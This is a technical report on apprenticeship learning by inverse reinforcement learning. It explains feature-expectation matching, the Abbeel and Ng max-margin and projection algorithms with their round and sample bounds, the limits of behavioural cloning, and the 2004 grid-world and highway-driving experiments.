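# Apprenticeship learning by inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a cost from an expert, optimising a policy, and why the cost is not determined

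## Learning a task from an expert when the cost is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot or a simulated driver, from an expert's demonstrations of a task. Researchers use it when nobody can write down exactly what the expert is trying to achieve. The agent should perform about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though it is never given that standard in numerical form.

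Highway driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver weighs up: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. To train a car by optimisation, an engineer must give each of these a numerical weight that sets how much of one to trade for another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. The goal can be stated in English, and they suggest "personal happiness", but it must then be written as a function of lanes, speeds and distances that a computer can evaluate. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Someone teaching a teenager to drive demonstrates the task instead of specifying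 weights.

### Costs, policies and the two directions of the problem

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices that follow one another under uncertainty. It consists of

- a set of states $s$, such as the positions of the car and its neighbours;
- a set of actions $a$, such as steering towards a lane;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
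- a starting distribution $p_0$ over states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a cost function $c(s,a)$, the number charged for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Discounting multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one now.

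Many authors, including Abbeel and Ng, write about maximising rewards instead of minimising costs. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped, so the two problems are the same. This report uses costs throughout, so lower is better.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

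where the average runs over the starting state, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices. What the reward-based papers call the value of a policy is the negative of this quantity.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the cost and looks for a policy with low $J_c$. Here the term covers both trial-and-error learning and exact planning, where the learner knows the transition probabilities and can compute the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, assumes that it is good under some cost, and looks for that cost. The behaviour is usually given as trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the classical form of the problem, in which the learner also knows the transition probabilities and only the cost is unknown.

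### Why expected cost is linear

Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $c(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. One feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might equal 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The designer chooses the features $\phi$. The weights $w$ are what nobody can state. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features:

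$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Because $w$ is constant, it comes straight out of the expectation, and the expected cost is linear in $\mu$:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected cost, whatever the weights $w$ are. A learner that knows nothing about $w$ can therefore still measure itself against the expert by comparing their feature expectations. It can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted sum of features over the recorded trajectories.

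The same thing works without features. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Grouping the terms of the expected cost by state-action pair instead of by time gives

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\rho_\pi$ for any cost at all. Feature expectations are a summary of the occupancy measure, since $\mu(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\phi(s,a)$. If the designer gives every state-action pair its own feature, the summary loses nothing and the two objects coincide.

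With fewer features they differ in an important way. An occupancy measure pins down the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, quote the formula, which reads the policy off as a share of visits:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

Feature expectations generally do not determine a policy, because very different ways of driving can produce the same total time in the middle lane and the same number of collisions.

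Apprenticeship learning also needs a way to combine policies. A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If it picks $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, then on average a fraction $\lambda$ of its episodes follow $\pi_1$ and the rest follow $\pi_2$, so its feature expectations are the weighted average $\lambda\mu(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\pi_2)$. Suppose the features are collisions and time off the road, with weights 0.8 and 0.1. A policy that avoids collisions by often swerving onto the shoulder has feature expectations $(0,4)$ and cost 0.4. A policy that stays on the road but collides more often has feature expectations $(2,0)$ and cost 1.6. An even mixture has feature expectations $(1,2)$ and cost 1.0, halfway between the two.

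A mixed policy flips its coin only once because flipping a new one at every step could produce behaviour that neither policy would. If one policy overtakes a truck on the left and the other overtakes it on the right, the car could wobble behind the truck and then run into it. Since its actions also depend on the flip, a mixed policy is not strictly a rule from the current state to action probabilities. Averaging the occupancy measures and applying the formula above gives an ordinary policy with the same expected cost as the mixture under every cost function.

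### Copying actions, matching performance, learning the cost

People may collect demonstrations for different purposes, and the field's terms do little to distinguish them. Abbeel and Ng treat "apprenticeship learning" and "imitation learning" as synonyms. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list apprenticeship learning as another name for behavioural cloning, although Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is not behavioural cloning.

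Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions by supervised learning, with each state in the demonstrations as an input and the expert's action in that state as the label. It needs no cost function or model of the environment, and it does not assume that the expert is optimal. Most apprenticeship methods before Abbeel and Ng's worked this way.

The standard objection is that the examples come from the wrong states. An expert who never drifts onto the shoulder leaves no record of how to get back from it. Once the cloned policy makes a small mistake it may reach states unlike anything in its data, where it makes further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Take a task of $T$ steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting, and suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert at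 a rate $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. The chance that it goes wrong at some point is at most $T\epsilon$, and going wrong can cost at most $T$, so

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand already makes the bound as large as the worst possible cost. Nor is the bound just pessimistic, because there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

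One remedy is to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state visited, and the learner refits its policy to all the data gathered so far. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The gain is large when mistakes are easy to recover from, because $u is then small, but when they are hard to recover from, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the gain disappears. The method also needs an expert who is available to label new states, so recorded demonstrations alone are not enough.

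Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that some of the quadratic growth in extra cost came from how earlier analyses measured the clone's fit to the expert. They used the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, follows the same rule at every time step and belongs to the class of policies the learner can represent, then for a fixed number of demonstrations the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. If the total cost of an episode also stays within a fixed range regardless of its length, the extra cost does not depend on $T$. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone worse relative to the expert.

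But when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, even for a smooth, deterministic expert and learner in a system that damps out disturbances on its own. In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is. Any simple policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two. Policies that commit to several actions at once did better in their simulations, and plain cloning is safe if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states.

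The lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, and they explicitly include IRL without further access to the environment. Ho and Ermon make a common argument for IRL, that compounding error is not an issue because a learned cost ranks whole trajectories, whereas cloning fits single decisions. Given the lower bound, the protection against compounding error seems to come less from the cost itself than from how the learner uses it. By planning in a known model, or by practising, the learner encounters the states that its own mistakes lead to and can work out which actions lower the cost again.

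Cloning is still widely used. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the RL methods in the same comparison failed to solve. It also repeats the old warning that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own.

Matching the expert's performance is a different target. If $c^*$ is the expert's true cost, the learner wants a policy with

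$$J_{c^*}(\pi)\le J_{c^*}(\pi_E)+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a tolerance on cost. Nothing here requires the learner to choose the expert's action in any particular state. A car that passes on the other side has matched the expert if the bill comes out the same, and it may even do better. Abbeel and Ng contrast this with a 1997 experiment in which a robot arm paid a quadratic penalty for straying from a demonstrated path. That suits an arm repeating one movement. On a highway the traffic is different every time, and retracing the expert's path would cause accidents. Nor does the expert have to be optimal: Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to do well under $c^*$, "without necessarily succeeding".

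Learning the cost itself is the most ambitious of these aims, and it is mainly useful when something changes. Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while a description of what the agent wants still applies. Economists have a similar motive, and Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little over time that economists could not predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. A model that recovered consumers' preferences under the high tax could simulate the alternatives, which a copy of existing behaviour could not. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off. But many different costs can account for the same behaviour, which is why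 the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed.

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at another. Arora and Doshi observe that two policies can be the same in every state but one and still perform very differently, if success at the task depends on that state. Two policies can also differ often and both be optimal, and two cost functions with nearly equal values can lead to quite different behaviour. Some recent theory therefore analyses the aims separately. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one analysis of how closely the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's and another of how accurately the method recovers the reward parameters.

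### Origins

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse question in 1964, before machine learning researchers took it up. He started from a given control law and looked for all the performance criteria that would make it optimal. He solved this fully for the narrow case of linear systems with a linear control law, a quadratic cost and a single control variable. Engineers came to call the problem inverse optimal control.

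Economists developed similar methods separately. In 1973, Daniel McFadden inferred people's preferences from their choices by treating each choice as the best available option plus some randomness that the observer cannot see. John Rust extended the approach in 1987 to people who plan ahead in an MDP. In this approach, called structural estimation, the researcher searches for the preferences whose optimal behaviour best fits the data, and has to solve the MDP again for each candidate. IRL later faced the same computational burden. The methods are similar enough that the economist O'Briant (2024) could run Rust's algorithm and two early IRL algorithms on the same small grid-shaped problems.

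In machine learning, the question dates from Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). He asked how to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. Part of the appeal was scientific, since the rewards that drive humans and animals are hard to specify by hand. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one from it. They named apprenticeship learning as a possible use. Abbeel and Ng took up that use in 2004 with a more relaxed goal. Their algorithm repeatedly guesses the cost, but its guarantee covers only the performance of the resulting policy, and it may never find the expert's cost.

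## The Abbeel and Ng algorithm and its guarantee

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's expected cost, whatever the weights are. But an RL solver takes a cost as input and cannot be given feature expectations as targets, so Abbeel and Ng give it a series of provisional costs. Each one penalises the remaining difference between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. At the end, the learner mixes the policies the solver returned.

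The learner is given everything about the MDP except the cost, along with $k$ features $\phi$, each between 0 and 1, and $m$ recorded trajectories of the expert. The true cost is $c^*=w^*\cdot\phi$, where the absolute values of the unknown weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1. The cost of a single step therefore lies between −1 and 1, with negative values acting as bonuses.

### The max-margin version

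The algorithm comes in two versions, which differ in how they choose the provisional costs. The max-margin version goes as follows.

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the expert's trajectories to get $\hat\mu_E$, an estimate of the expert's feature expectations.
2. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$, exactly or by simulation.
3. In round $i$, find the weights $w_i$, as a vector of length at most 1, that make the expert cheaper than every earlier policy by the widest possible margin:
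$$t_i=\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_{j<i}\ w\cdot(\mu_j-\hat\mu_E).$$
4. If the margin $t_i$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop and go to step 6.
5. Otherwise solve the MDP with cost $w_i\cdot\phi$, add the resulting policy $\pi_i$ to the collection, compute its feature expectations $\mu_i$, and return to step 3 for the next round.
6. Find the mixture of the collected policies whose feature expectations are closest to $\hat\mu_E$, and return that mixed policy.

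Recordings are finite, so in practice step 1 cuts off the infinite sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, stopping after 688 steps changes any feature's total by at most 0.1, out of a maximum of 100.

Step 3 is the IRL part and step 5 is the RL part. The algorithm alternates between them and uses each cost for only one round.

Step 3 is also the problem that a support vector machine solves in classification, which is to separate two groups of points with a plane that leaves the widest possible gap. Here the expert's feature expectations form one group, the learner's form the other, and $w_i$ is the direction perpendicular to the plane, so existing software can find it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, therefore treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. In each round, RL looks for a policy that the classifier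 would label as the expert's.

If the solver and the estimate of the expert are exact, each round with a positive margin $t_i$ produces a new policy. Under $w_i$, every earlier policy costs at least $t_i$ more than the expert, but the new policy costs no more than the expert, because the expert's own behaviour is one of the policies the solver optimises over. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any cost, so a solver that returns deterministic policies must eventually run out of new ones, and the margin must reach zero. That could take extremely long, which is why the bound on the number of rounds matters.

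Each policy's feature expectations are also a point in $k$-dimensional space. By mixing policies, the learner can reach any point in the convex hull of the collected points, the region they enclose. The margin is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest point of this region, $\bar\mu$. For any weights of length at most 1, the smallest gap between the expert and the collected policies cannot exceed the gap between the expert and the mixture $\bar\mu$, which is $w\cdot(\bar\mu-\hat\mu_E)$, and this cannot exceed the distance. Weights of length 1 that point from $\hat\mu_E$ towards $\bar\mu$ make the smallest gap equal to this distance, because a collected point that lay closer in that direction would allow a mixture nearer than $\bar\mu$. So when the algorithm stops, some mixture is within $\epsilon$ of the expert.

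### Three roads

Suppose the task is one choice among three roads. Road A has features $(1,0)$, road B has $(0,1)$ and road C has $(0,0)$. The expert takes A and B half the time each, so $\mu_E=(0.5,0.5)$. The learner starts with C.

| Round | Roads so far | Nearest mixture | Margin | Cost weights | Solver returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | all C, $(0,0)$ | 0.707 | $(-0.707,-0.707)$ | A, after a tie with B |
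| 2 | C, A | half C, half A, $(0.5,0)$ | 0.5 | $(0,-1)$ | B |
| 3 | C, A, B | half A, half B, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0 | none needed | (stop) |

In round 1 the expert collects more of both features than the learner, so the weights give both features a bonus. Once the learner has road A, a mixture can match the expert on the first feature but still falls short on the second, so the round 2 weights put the whole bonus on the second. With road B in the collection, an even mixture of A and B matches the expert exactly.

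The last weights the solver received were $(0,-1)$, or $(0,1)$ in the reward notation of the original paper. They are a poor guide to what the expert wants, because under them road A is worth no more than road C, although the expert takes A half the time and never takes C. RL on those weights alone would produce a policy that always takes B, which is as far from the expert in feature space as C was. If the true cost were −1 for taking road A and 0 otherwise, the expert and the mixture would both have an average cost of −0.5, while always taking B would have a cost of 0.

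A better final cost would not fix this. Equal bonuses for A and B make every split between them optimal, so a solver may not return the even one. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, which include matching an expert. For some of these goals, no fixed cost makes only the right policies optimal, because the goal requires randomness and any fixed cost has a deterministic optimal policy.

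The algorithm must also keep the earlier policies in the collection. If step 3 compared the expert only with the latest policy, it would respond to A by rewarding B and penalising A. The solver would then return B, the next round would reverse the weights, and the learner would alternate between the two roads forever. Arbital describes the same danger using a game, where responding only to the opponent's last move is generally a bad idea.

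### The projection version

The second version needs no quadratic programming or support vector machine software. Instead of searching all the mixtures in every round, it keeps track of one running mixture with feature expectations $\bar\mu$, starting from $\bar\mu_0=\mu_0$. Each round uses the difference between the learner and the expert as the cost weights,

$$w_i=\bar\mu_{i-1}-\hat\mu_E,\qquad t_i=\|w_i\|_2,$$

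so a feature that the learner accumulates too much of becomes expensive, and one that it accumulates too little of earns a bonus. If $t_i$ is above the tolerance, the solver returns a policy with feature expectations $\mu_i$, and the running point moves along the line towards it until it is as close as it can get to the expert:

$$\bar\mu_i=\bar\mu_{i-1}+\alpha_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu_{i-1}),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{(\mu_i-\bar\mu_{i-1})\cdot(\hat\mu_E-\bar\mu_{i-1})}{\|\mu_i-\bar\mu_{i-1}\|_2^2}.$$

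On the three roads, the first two margins are again 0.707 and 0.5, but then the versions differ. The projection version can only blend road B into its existing half-and-half mixture of C and A. The closest mixture it can reach is $(0.3,0.4)$, which is 0.224 from the expert and still contains 30% of road C. Further rounds alternate between A and B and bring the margin down to 0.186 and then 0.163. At that point C makes up 22% of the mixture, and its share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

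Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a convex set. At each step, Frank-Wolfe replaces the function with a linear approximation, finds the point of the set that minimises the approximation, and moves part of the way there. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert, and the set contains the feature expectations of all possible policies. The gradient is the weight vector $w_i$, and minimising a linear function over the set means solving an MDP. They note that the name "projection method" is slightly ironic, because Frank-Wolfe is appealing for avoiding projection onto the whole set, which can have a corner for every deterministic policy.

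Road C fades slowly because of a known weakness of Frank-Wolfe, which an "away step" remedies by taking weight directly off the policy in the mixture that contributes most to the error. Zahavy and colleagues prove that with away steps the error shrinks geometrically, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The rate depends on the shape of the set of feature expectations, and they leave open how to bound it using the properties of the MDP.

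The max-margin version corresponds to the "fully corrective" form of Frank-Wolfe, which recomputes the best mixture in every round. The 2021 paper infers that this version should converge faster and says the 2004 experiments showed it. But Abbeel and Ng reported similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose the algorithm has produced a policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\epsilon$. Its performance guarantee takes one line:

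$$|J_{c^*}(\tilde\pi)-J_{c^*}(\pi_E)|=|w^*\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E)|\le\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

The equality follows from the linearity of expected cost. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because the absolute values of the entries of $w^*$ add up to at most 1, and a vector's length never exceeds that sum. The argument does not depend on which weights the expert has, so the same bound covers every allowed weight vector. It also does not involve $w_i$, so it holds even if none of the provisional costs resembles the true one.

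A designer who would rather not deploy a mixture can choose one policy from the collection. The mixture's cost is an average of the policies' costs, so at least one policy costs no more than $\epsilon$ above the expert. Which one depends on the unknown $w^*$, so the designer has to look at what the policies do and pick. The designer needs to inspect at most $k+1$ of them, where $k$ is the number of features, because some mixture of that many has the same feature expectations as the original. Alternatively, the designer can merge the mixture into one ordinary policy by averaging occupancy measures, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) suggest for the output of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. They consider the result simpler to describe and more natural as a rule of behaviour.

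The guarantee covers only averages. An expert who has one minor collision on every trip has the same expected number of collisions as a mixed policy that has none on half its trips and two on the others, but someone who cares about the worst trips would prefer the expert. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the goal to matching the whole distribution of total rewards, again for any weights on known features. The learner's actions must then depend on how much of each feature it has accumulated so far, and the class of policies it must consider may become too large.

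### How many rounds

Theorem 1 in Abbeel and Ng's paper states that, when the expert's feature expectations are known exactly, both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that every round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a certain factor.

Let $e$ be the vector from the learner's current mixture to the expert's point, so that the current distance is $t=\|e\|_2$, and let $v$ be the vector from the mixture to the new policy's point. The solver chose the new policy by minimising a cost whose weights point in the direction of $-e$, so the new point lies as far as possible in the direction of $e$. The solver could have chosen the expert's behaviour, so the new point lies at least as far in that direction as the expert's point, which means $e\cdot v\ge e\cdot e=t^2$.

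Mixing the new policy with the old mixture moves the learner along $v$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $e$ and $v$, the closest it can get to the expert is $t\sin\theta$. The inequality above gives $\cos\theta\ge t/\|v\|_2$, so the angle cannot be too wide. Each feature total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no two points are further apart than $D=\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$. Putting these together,

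$$t_{\text{new}}\le t\sqrt{1-\frac{t^2}{D^2}}\le t\cdot\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+t^2}}.$$

The projection version moves to this closest point. The max-margin version searches all the mixtures, including this one, so it gets at least as close in the same round. As long as $t$ is above $\epsilon$, each round multiplies the distance by at most $D/\sqrt{D^2+\epsilon^2}$. The distance starts no higher than $D$, so it falls to $\epsilon$ after roughly $2(D/\epsilon)^2\ln(D/\epsilon)$ rounds, which is Theorem 1.

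Feature totals can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the totals and the accuracy by $1-\gamma$ makes the accuracy easier to interpret, because every total then lies between 0 and 1. With 64 features and a scaled accuracy of 0.1, $D/\epsilon$ is 80 and the bound is about 56,000 rounds, each of which requires solving an MDP.

Much of that comes from loose counting. The argument treats every round as if the distance were already down to $\epsilon$, where progress is slowest. If we use the actual distance $t$, the same inequality implies that $D^2/t^2$ grows by at least 1 per round. The distance after $i$ rounds is then at most $D/\sqrt{i+1}$, so 6,400 rounds are enough. This removes the logarithm from the bound, an improvement that Zahavy and colleagues obtained from the standard theory of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. The new bound is still a worst case, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving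 experiments for only 30 rounds.

### How many demonstrations

Theorem 1 takes the expert's feature expectations as exact. With only $m$ trajectories to average, Theorem 2 says that the learner's expected cost is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof allows half the error for the gap between the learner and the estimate $\hat\mu_E$, which Theorem 1 controls, and half for the gap between the estimate and its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean, limits the chance of a large error in any one feature. Summing these limits over the $k$ features bounds the chance that any of them has a large error. The errors could all occur at once, so each feature has to be accurate to within $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$, which produces the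 factor of $k$ in front.

For 64 features, a scaled accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's guarantee requires about 100,000 trajectories. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a huge MDP with a few well-chosen features needs no more demonstrations than a small one. But 100,000 is far more than anyone is likely to record. In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration of each style, which is far too little for the guarantee to apply.

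In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire later derived a lower trajectory requirement for their own algorithm. When the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the error in a policy's cost is at most the largest error in any single feature, so the leading factor of $k$ drops out. In the same example, their formula gives about 14,000 trajectories. They believe this part of their analysis also applies to the projection version, citing a conversation with Abbeel, but they do not give a proof.

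A sampled estimate can also be impossible to match. If the expert happens to have no collisions in ten short recordings, there may be no policy that averages zero collisions. In that case the estimate lies outside the set of achievable feature expectations, and the margin never reaches zero. Abbeel and Ng handle this in a longer proof, which shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the projection version also needs to cap the step $\alpha_i$ at 1. Without the cap, the running point can leave the set, and no mixed policy then corresponds to it.

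### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only what the features measure. Suppose the expert gives cyclists plenty of room and no feature records the distance to a cyclist. The learner can match the expert on lanes and collisions and still pass cyclists too closely. Abbeel and Ng state that the loss grows in proportion to the part of the true cost that the features cannot express. If that part is at most $\eta$ in magnitude at every step, it can change the expected cost of any policy by up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. It could lower the expert's cost and raise the learner's, so the gap between them can widen by up to $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the extra loss can reach 10, on a scale where the worst possible cost is 100.

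Adding features reduces this error but requires more demonstrations. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, giving every state-action pair its own feature produces 65,536 features, and Theorem 2 would require about 194 million trajectories instead of 100,000. Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction of features as an open problem. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) addressed it in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated highway.

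The algorithm also needs a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for any cost it is given, which requires either known transition probabilities or a simulator. If the solver's policy is within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ of the best under the projection version's weights, the inequality in the proof weakens to $e\cdot v\ge t^2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and the distance keeps falling while $t^2$ exceeds $\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore require $\epsilon\ge\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}}$, so a target of 0.1 needs a solver accurate to 0.01. The square arises because the weights shrink as the learner approaches the expert, which also shrinks the remaining differences in cost. Their quantum algorithm reduces the computation per round when there are many features or actions, but it scales much worse with the required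 accuracy and leaves the bound on the number of rounds unchanged.

A more serious failure occurs when the learner cannot do something that the expert can, because the proof assumes that the solver can reproduce the expert's behaviour. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the RL agent cannot learn to. Collecting a star then becomes the clearest difference between the human and the agent, so the weights put a large bonus on it. The agent keeps trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by playing in its own way. Arbital proposes that the human look at the weights, stop collecting stars and demonstrate the game again.

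### A guarantee in both directions

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound limits the absolute difference between the learner's cost and the expert's, so the learner's cost can be neither more than $\epsilon$ above the expert's nor more than $\epsilon$ below it. Syed and Schapire note that the apprentice will therefore do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly". In their driving simulator, one expert drove at the slowest speed and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. The policy from the projection version of the algorithm matched the expert's speed and both averages.

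According to Arbital, the method directly imitates the expert, reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration and can never do better than the expert. This is true of the mixture, up to the tolerance, but not of every policy in the collection. In the three-road example, if only road A carries a bonus, the policy that always takes A has a cost of −1, compared with the expert's −0.5. The algorithm finds this policy but cannot identify it as better. Someone who knows the task's purpose could pick it out by inspection.

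The guarantee is symmetric because the learner does not know the signs of the weights. It has to hold for every weight vector of length at most 1, which includes both $w$ and $-w$. If a policy has a lower cost than the expert under $w$, its cost is higher by the same amount under $-w$. Nothing in the algorithm rules out that an expert who often crashes wants to crash, in which case a learner that crashed less would be failing at the task. Knowing the signs, for instance that collisions are never good, would rule out one vector from each such pair, and Syed and Schapire use that knowledge to give a one-sided guarantee.

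## Tests in simulation and on real machines

With 64 features, the guarantee in Theorem 2 requires about 100,000 demonstrations. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated problem with 64 features, and it came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations.

### A grid with 64 regions

The problem was set on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent tried to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave the learner one feature per region, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. Each region had a 10% chance of having a bonus of random size, so a typical grid had only about six regions with bonuses. The expert followed an optimal policy for those bonuses, and the learner received only the expert's trajectories.

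They compared the algorithm with three simple imitators that never infer a cost:

- one repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and moves at random elsewhere;
- one chooses actions at random, as often as the expert chose them in that region;
- one always takes the expert's most common action in that region.

The first imitator needed far more trajectories than the algorithm because the grid has 16,384 cells and the imitator learns nothing about a cell the expert has not visited. The other two did better than the first when data were scarce but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for all 256 cells of a region is too crude. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when Abbeel and Ng gave it the locations of the bonuses but not their sizes.

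The comparison favors the algorithm because it had the exact transition probabilities and an exact solver, while the imitation methods used neither. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of a compact cost from the benefit of knowing the transition probabilities. The expert was also optimal for a cost that the features could express exactly. The reported score is for the best policy in the collection, which Abbeel and Ng could identify only because they had written the true cost.

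Part of the gap between the theorem and the experiment comes from the features. The theorem allows any 64 features between 0 and 1, but here the agent is in exactly one region at a time, so the scaled feature expectations add up to 1. Two such vectors are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, compared with 8 in the general case. For a scaled accuracy of 0.1, this reduces the earlier bound on the number of rounds from 6,400 to 200. Estimating the expert's feature expectations also takes fewer trajectories. The expected squared error after $m$ trajectories is at most $1/m$, however many regions there are, and a standard concentration inequality then gives about 3,000 trajectories instead of 100,000. That is still much more than "a few", but the theorem has to cover every possible weight vector and an unlucky sample, while the experiment averaged over 20 random grids.

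### Five driving styles

The second experiment had no true cost. One of the authors drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could move into any lane or off the road on either side. Since it could not brake, leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane or side of the road, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

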